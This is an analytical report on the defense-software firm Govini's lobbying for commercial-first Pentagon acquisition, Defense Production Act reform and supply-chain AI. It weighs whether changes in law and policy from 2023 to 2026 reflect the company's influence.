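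Restating the rule would not have changed anyone's legal duty, because it already applied to the Pentagon. But it would have given software companies another provision to cite in the law that governs the office they hoped to sell to. The other six reforms would mostly help manufacturers and the officials who fund them, and they reflect Nadaner's former job running industrial policy. He also wanted to narrow the law so that presidents could not use it to promote green energy without a direct link to military or essential public needs.

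### Nadaner on the 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on defense acquisition on 9 April 2025, and Nadaner praised it the next day in a Defense One article, *Trump's defense-acquisition executive order hits the right notes* (2025). The main point he added was about the commercial preference, which the order did not mention by its original name, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. He wrote that the Pentagon had rarely obeyed this law in 30 years. If it did, he argued, officials would often not need the special purchasing routes reformers had invented to get around the normal system.

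He thought the opportunity was large because nearly 1,200 of the Pentagon's roughly 2,000 acquisition programs were business systems. He wrote that staff who buy the most advanced weapons often track them with spreadsheets, emails and conference calls, and he saw no good reason the military couldn't manage spare parts more like Caterpillar or Walmart manages its stock. He said commercial software for this was ready to use the day an office signed a contract, and he called a large government project to build the same thing "industrial-level malpractice".

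Nadaner also proposed doubling the length of program managers' postings, which is unrelated to software. Managers usually change jobs every two to three years, often just as they begin to understand a complex program. He thought this change would do more than any other workforce reform, and he cited as an example Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's nuclear program for nearly three decades.

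### What the executives have said about AI

Murphy Dougherty has argued for more spending on AI. She said on the 2023 podcast that the Pentagon's fiscal 2024 budget request listed about 600 AI programs and $1.8 billion, but that Govini's data showed the department spending more than $8 billion a year. She thought the higher figure was closer to what the country needed. She didn't explain what Govini counted as AI, and a broader definition could account for much of the difference.

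She also said that people in the Pentagon were afraid of generative AI. The department had just created Task Force Lima to develop guardrails for it. She approved of the task force because she thought guardrails would make officials comfortable enough to adopt the technology, but she didn't say what the guardrails should be.

Nadaner wrote in 2025 that the Pentagon had used commercial AI "to great effect" in intelligence, targeting and other combat operations, but that logistics had fallen behind. He wanted to connect the supply chain to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. He called the available logistics software "already developed, tested, and validated" but cited no test results.

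In her 2026 essay, Murphy Dougherty promises "coordinated human-machine execution" but doesn't specify which steps a person must approve. She says the company wants to support the people who do this work, not replace their effort. Nadaner's request for ten industrial experts also implies he wanted people as well as software to guide DPA awards.

Neither executive says in these statements whether a person must approve a lethal strike, who should test military AI or which uses the government should forbid. This is unsurprising, since Govini forecasts parts shortages. But officers who use its resupply forecasts in the Army's NGC2 system still need to know how often the forecasts are wrong and when to override them.

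### The objection from the 1990s

The most serious objection to the executives' program concerns price. The Stimson Center, in *Acquisition Reform, at a Crossroads*, argues that Congress has already tried this kind of reform, with bad results. A 1962 law required contractors without competitors to give the Pentagon cost data so officials could judge whether their prices were reasonable. The 1994 law that Nadaner wants the Pentagon to enforce raised the contract threshold for this requirement from $100,000 to $500,000, and by 2018 Congress had raised it to $2 million.

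Sellers of commercial products don't have to provide certified cost data. The 1994 law also let the Pentagon treat a product as commercial if it was "of a type" sold to the public, even if the public had never bought it. By 2012 the Pentagon wanted Congress to narrow this definition because it believed companies had abused it. Industry leaders replied that a narrower definition would drive companies away from defense work, and the proposal failed.

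The think tank also cites a Pentagon study which found that contractors paid shareholders 73 percent more cash in the 2010s than in the 2000s, while spending less on investment and research. This is weak evidence against commercial buying in particular, because many other things affect what a company pays its shareholders.

The point about prices is much stronger. The government can compare its price for an ordinary commercial product with what private customers pay. Govini's subscribers are all federal, so the Navy has no private price to compare with what it pays for Ark.

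Nadaner's 2025 article also praised the FoRGED Act, a Senate bill that would have further weakened price oversight. According to the Stimson Center, the bill would have excused "nontraditional" contractors from providing certified cost data and counted companies whose revenue grew by more than 30 percent a year as nontraditional. Based on Sacra's estimate of its sales, Govini might have qualified on growth alone.

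Reform advocates reply that knowing a contractor's costs doesn't guarantee a good result. Jacques Gansler, who ran Pentagon acquisition for a time under President Clinton, wrote in 1995 that cost-based contracting ensures money is "legitimately spent, which is very different from being cost effective". He also thought the government's cost checks were too intrusive for commercial companies whose technology the Pentagon needed.

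The Council for Citizens Against Government Waste argues on behalf of taxpayers, in *Executive Order Expedites Defense Procurement and Increases Reliance on Private Sector*, that building a new system can waste far more than overpaying for an existing one. In an extreme example, the Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on software to control GPS satellites, then canceled the program in April 2026, according to GAO. A commercial product might not have been able to do that job, but the loss shows how expensive a failed development project can be.

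Another possible reply, based on Nadaner's claim that the Pentagon rarely obeyed the 1994 law, is that the commercial preference has never been properly tried. This is compatible with the Stimson Center's account, since contractors may have used the loose definition of "commercial" to avoid scrutiny of their prices while the Pentagon kept commissioning custom software.

The advocates' case is strongest when several companies compete. An agency that wants supply chain software can compare offers from the nine holders of SCRIPTS, and that competition partly replaces cost data as a check on price. The case is weaker once an office has loaded its data into one company's platform and trained its staff to use it, because switching suppliers then takes time and money. Nadaner wrote that subscription software avoids "vendor lock", but he didn't explain how a customer would move its data and working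 methods to a rival.

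## Have law and policy moved Govini's way, and did its advocacy matter?

Since April 2025, federal rules on buying commercial products have moved strongly in the direction Govini wants. The company's other requests have fared worse. The Pentagon still gets its money late, and Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) only for months at a time, without reforming it. No known public evidence shows that Govini caused any of these changes. Larger companies, both parties in Congress and the Trump administration also wanted the changes to the commercial buying rules, which would probably have happened without Govini.

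| Govini's request | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the commercial preference | Executive orders of 9 and 16 April 2025; Pentagon "commercial-first" policy of 7 November 2025 | Ordered |
| Enforce the commercial preference | Fiscal 2026 NDAA (December 2025) extended it to contractors and subcontractors | Enacted |
| Use supply chain data and software | Fiscal 2024 NDAA (December 2023) created a pilot program that allows commercial tools | Enacted |
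| Use more AI in acquisition and logistics | November 2025 policy made flexible contracts the default for software of all kinds | Ordered, but not specific to AI |
| Avoid stopgap funding (probable request) | Stopgap law of 2 September 2026 runs to 11 December | Not achieved |
| Renew the DPA | Short extensions, the latest to 11 December 2026 | Temporary |
| Reform the DPA | House committee approved H.R. 7688 on 15 April 2026 | Pending |

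### Commercial buying

In Executive Order 14265 of 9 April 2025, President Trump told the defense secretary to plan an acquisition reform that gave first preference to commercial products. Nadaner complained that the order didn't name the 1994 law behind that preference. On 16 April Trump signed Executive Order 14271, which named the law and covered every federal agency. Officials who want to buy a non-commercial product must now justify it to a senior colleague and support the case with market research.

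Congress was working on its own reforms. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced the FoRGED Act in December 2024. Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, followed with the SPEED Act in June 2025. Neither bill became law on its own, but the two committees put much of both bills into the NDAA for fiscal 2026.

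The final NDAA kept the provision most useful to Govini, which extended the commercial preference to prime contractors and subcontractors. It also raised to $10 million the contract value above which companies must give the Pentagon certified cost data. The Stimson Center had warned about this kind of change, but the increase makes little difference to Govini because sellers of commercial products were already exempt.

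Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, went further on 7 November 2025. His "commercial-first" policy favors products that companies can deliver quickly, even if they don't meet every technical specification. For software development, offices must by default use flexible contracts that avoid many of the normal purchasing rules, according to *Defense Acquisition System Reforms* (Swabb, Olsen and colleagues, 2025). New portfolio executives can also move money among related programs, which might help a manager who wants to buy Ark midyear.

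Under another of Hegseth's changes, the Pentagon now wants at least two qualified sources for every critical component. This could matter more to Govini than the commercial preference, because to comply, a program office first has to find out which of its parts come from a single supplier, and that is one of Ark's main uses.

Swabb and colleagues, lawyers at WilmerHale, point out that Hegseth's policy announcement left the underlying statutes in place. As before, only contracting officers can commit the government to a purchase.

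The administration continued in 2026 with Executive Order 14402 on 30 April and a memo from Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg on 14 September. Inside Government Contracts' *Stephanie Barna*, a page of posts by a former general counsel of the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the memo as a move toward commercial contracting, with fewer audits. The memo also directs the Pentagon to rely less on the Cost Accounting Standards, which apply only to government contractors. Companies that build custom equipment probably benefit most, since those standards generally don't apply to commercial products.

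The NDAA for fiscal 2027 could bring Govini both gains and losses. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to FOX 9's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). In October the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

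The Chamber, the country's largest business lobby, objects to a provision on data rights that appears in both versions. According to its letter, the government would get "government purpose rights" in everything a contractor delivers, unless the contractor could prove it was entitled to keep more control. Such rights let the government share technical data with other contractors for its own purposes. If the final law applied this rule to subscription software, an office could switch from Ark to a rival more easily. But this description of the provision comes from an opponent, and the letter doesn't explain how the rule would treat commercial software.

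### Supply chain software and AI

The phrase in Govini's lobbying reports, "supply chain data and technology integration", is too vague to identify a particular provision. The closest match in law is a pilot program in the NDAA for fiscal 2024, a bill Nadaner lobbied on. The program requires the Pentagon's acquisition office to analyze, map and monitor the supply chains of up to five weapons, and lets officials use commercial tools, including AI.

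This describes Ark well, but it fits rival products equally well. The law allows commercial tools without requiring them, and it doesn't use Govini's phrase. The match is therefore weak evidence that Govini influenced the law, though the law shows that Congress was interested in this kind of software by the end of 2023.

The Pentagon wants better supply chain data too. Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, told Congress in *On the State of the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) that his department was building a combined picture of demand for weapons and industry's capacity to supply them. He also said the fiscal 2026 NDAA had given more flexible funding to a program that strengthens weak suppliers.

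This interest won't necessarily produce sales for Govini. In October 2025 Duffey's office launched its own marketplace, which matches the military's manufacturing needs with spare capacity in government-owned plants and depots. Some of the marketplace's functions are close to Govini's business.

AI for logistics has benefited mainly from the general push for commercial software. The largest new request for military autonomy is for weapons. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. Govini, which forecasts parts shortages, has little to gain from that request, even if Congress approves it in full.

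### Late budgets

Stopgap funding has worsened since Nadaner lobbied on it in 2024. Fiscal 2025 was the first full year the military spent under a continuing resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Fiscal 2027 began under another continuing resolution, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

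Both chambers have drafted full-year bills worth more than $1 trillion. House appropriators released theirs in June 2026 (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*), but the Senate Appropriations Committee was still preparing its own for a committee vote in mid-November, less than four weeks before the stopgap money runs out.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress let most of the DPA lapse in October 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In November, Congress revived the law until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The NDAA for fiscal 2026 then extended it to 30 September.

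The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of the current stopgap law, would move the DPA's expiry date again, to 11 December 2026. The enacted law set the same date for other programs in the draft, including a federal fund for modernizing technology, so the DPA's extension almost certainly became law too.

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0. But no senator had introduced a matching bill by 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

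The bill partly overlaps with the reforms Nadaner proposed to the same committee in 2024. He wanted a capital account to support loan guarantees, and the bill would raise the amount the DPA fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. However, the Pentagon also proposed a higher limit in 2024, so the idea may not have come from Govini. Nadaner also wanted to narrow the president's powers. The bill would let presidents give government orders priority only in a declared emergency or disaster, but it would also widen the definition of national defense to emphasize public health.

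His proposal to run the DPA's grants and loans closer to Washington had a mixed reception. H.R. 7688 would give more authority to officials who coordinate the law across the government. But the subcommittee's new chairman, Warren Davidson of Ohio, held a hearing in August 2025 at the Dayton base that now administers the program, and called for "enhancing" the base's role. The office there had more than 60 staff, including engineers and scientists, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Securing the Supply Chain* (2026).

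The request that would have helped Govini most was to plan DPA decisions with commercial software and restate the commercial preference in the law. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill's main changes mentions neither idea. The summary may have omitted a short clause, but the software proposal was evidently not a major part of the bill.

Govini could still benefit from a larger DPA program. The Pentagon awarded about $2.8 billion to 194 projects from fiscal 2020 to 2024, but requested roughly $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. If Congress provides close to that much, officials will have many more suppliers to assess, whether or not the law mentions software.

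### Testing Govini's influence

Convincing evidence of influence would be specific to Govini, such as a bill that copied wording the company had drafted, a sponsor who publicly credited it, or an appropriation for something only Ark could provide. No sponsor is known to have credited Govini, and no appropriation is known to name Ark. The company's public proposals mostly describe aims rather than offer bill text, so they contain little distinctive wording to look for in the laws.

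Requests that few others made are the most useful test of Govini's influence, because their success would be hard to explain without the company. The best example is Nadaner's proposal for DPA planning software, which has had no known success so far. The commercial preference is a poor test because so many others asked for it too.

The timing also makes it less likely that Govini's White House lobbying played a large role. Nadaner published his article the day after the first executive order. The second order came six days after the article and named the law he had complained about, but the White House was probably well into preparing the order by then. Marble Arch began working for Govini on 24 November 2025, after Trump had signed both April orders and Hegseth had announced his changes.

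Govini's lobbying could have affected Executive Order 14402, which Trump signed a month after the quarter in which the company reported contacting the White House and the budget office. But the timing is equally consistent with influence by any other company that lobbied on acquisition that winter.

There are strong explanations for these changes other than Govini's advocacy. Palantir sued the Army over the commercial preference and won in 2016, years before Govini registered lobbyists. In September 2025 Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator, and Katherine Boyle, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, backed the "commercial first" model in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Their article, *US could lose next major war due to Pentagon's 'broken' acquisition system* (2025), made much the same case as Nadaner's, that buying commercial products would save years of development and billions of dollars.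 Andreessen Horowitz invests in many defense start-ups, so it had broader reasons than Govini to want the change.

Support also came from both parties. Rogers and Smith sponsored the SPEED Act together, and their committee approved the fiscal 2027 NDAA 44 to 12, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14-hour debate* (2026). The vote in the full House was much closer, but Democrats objected mainly to the bill's cost, the war with Iran and military cooperation with Israel, so the result doesn't suggest that acquisition reform had become partisan.

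The administration needed little persuading either. In July 2025 Duffey told the House Armed Services Committee that he wanted flexible contracts, less bureaucracy and more start-ups among the Pentagon's suppliers, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Seeks to Deliver Innovative Capability at Speed, Scale* (2025).

Govini's advocacy may still have had a smaller effect. Nadaner or a colleague may have helped a committee aide with a sentence in the 2023 pilot program, or given an official a useful example, and lobbying reports would not show either.

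### Whether new rules change what the Pentagon buys

A company that wins a change in the rules may still see no change in purchasing. Susanna Blume, who once ran the Pentagon's cost assessment office, argues in *The Ever-Changing, Unchanged Defense Acquisition System* (2026) that Congress and the Pentagon have reformed acquisition almost constantly for decades and are still dissatisfied with the results. Blume, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers the process good enough already. She wants Congress and the Pentagon to stop changing it because repeated reorganization takes up time that staff need for realistic schedules, sound cost estimates and good contracts.

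Blume's own evidence shows that some reforms work. She writes that the changes of the 2000s controlled costs and delays, and she cites the number of programs per year, before and after a 2009 law, that overran their budgets badly enough to require a report to Congress. She warns that greater speed under the current reforms will mean higher costs or lower quality, which few officials admit.

The commercial preference, which Nadaner says the Pentagon has rarely obeyed, supports her argument. The new orders and signed memos make the preference harder to ignore, but 167,000 acquisition staff still have to apply it. Better evidence of change would be a rising share of software spending on commercial products, or the cancellation of government-built systems that duplicate them.

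Govini's contracts don't show whether its advocacy mattered. Its work on the Minuteman III began well before the recent reforms, so the company could evidently sell under the old rules. It won its place on SCRIPTS in a competition, and it received its latest Army contract while stopgap funding was in force. These awards show that military offices want the product, but those offices could want it even if no one in Congress had listened to Govini.
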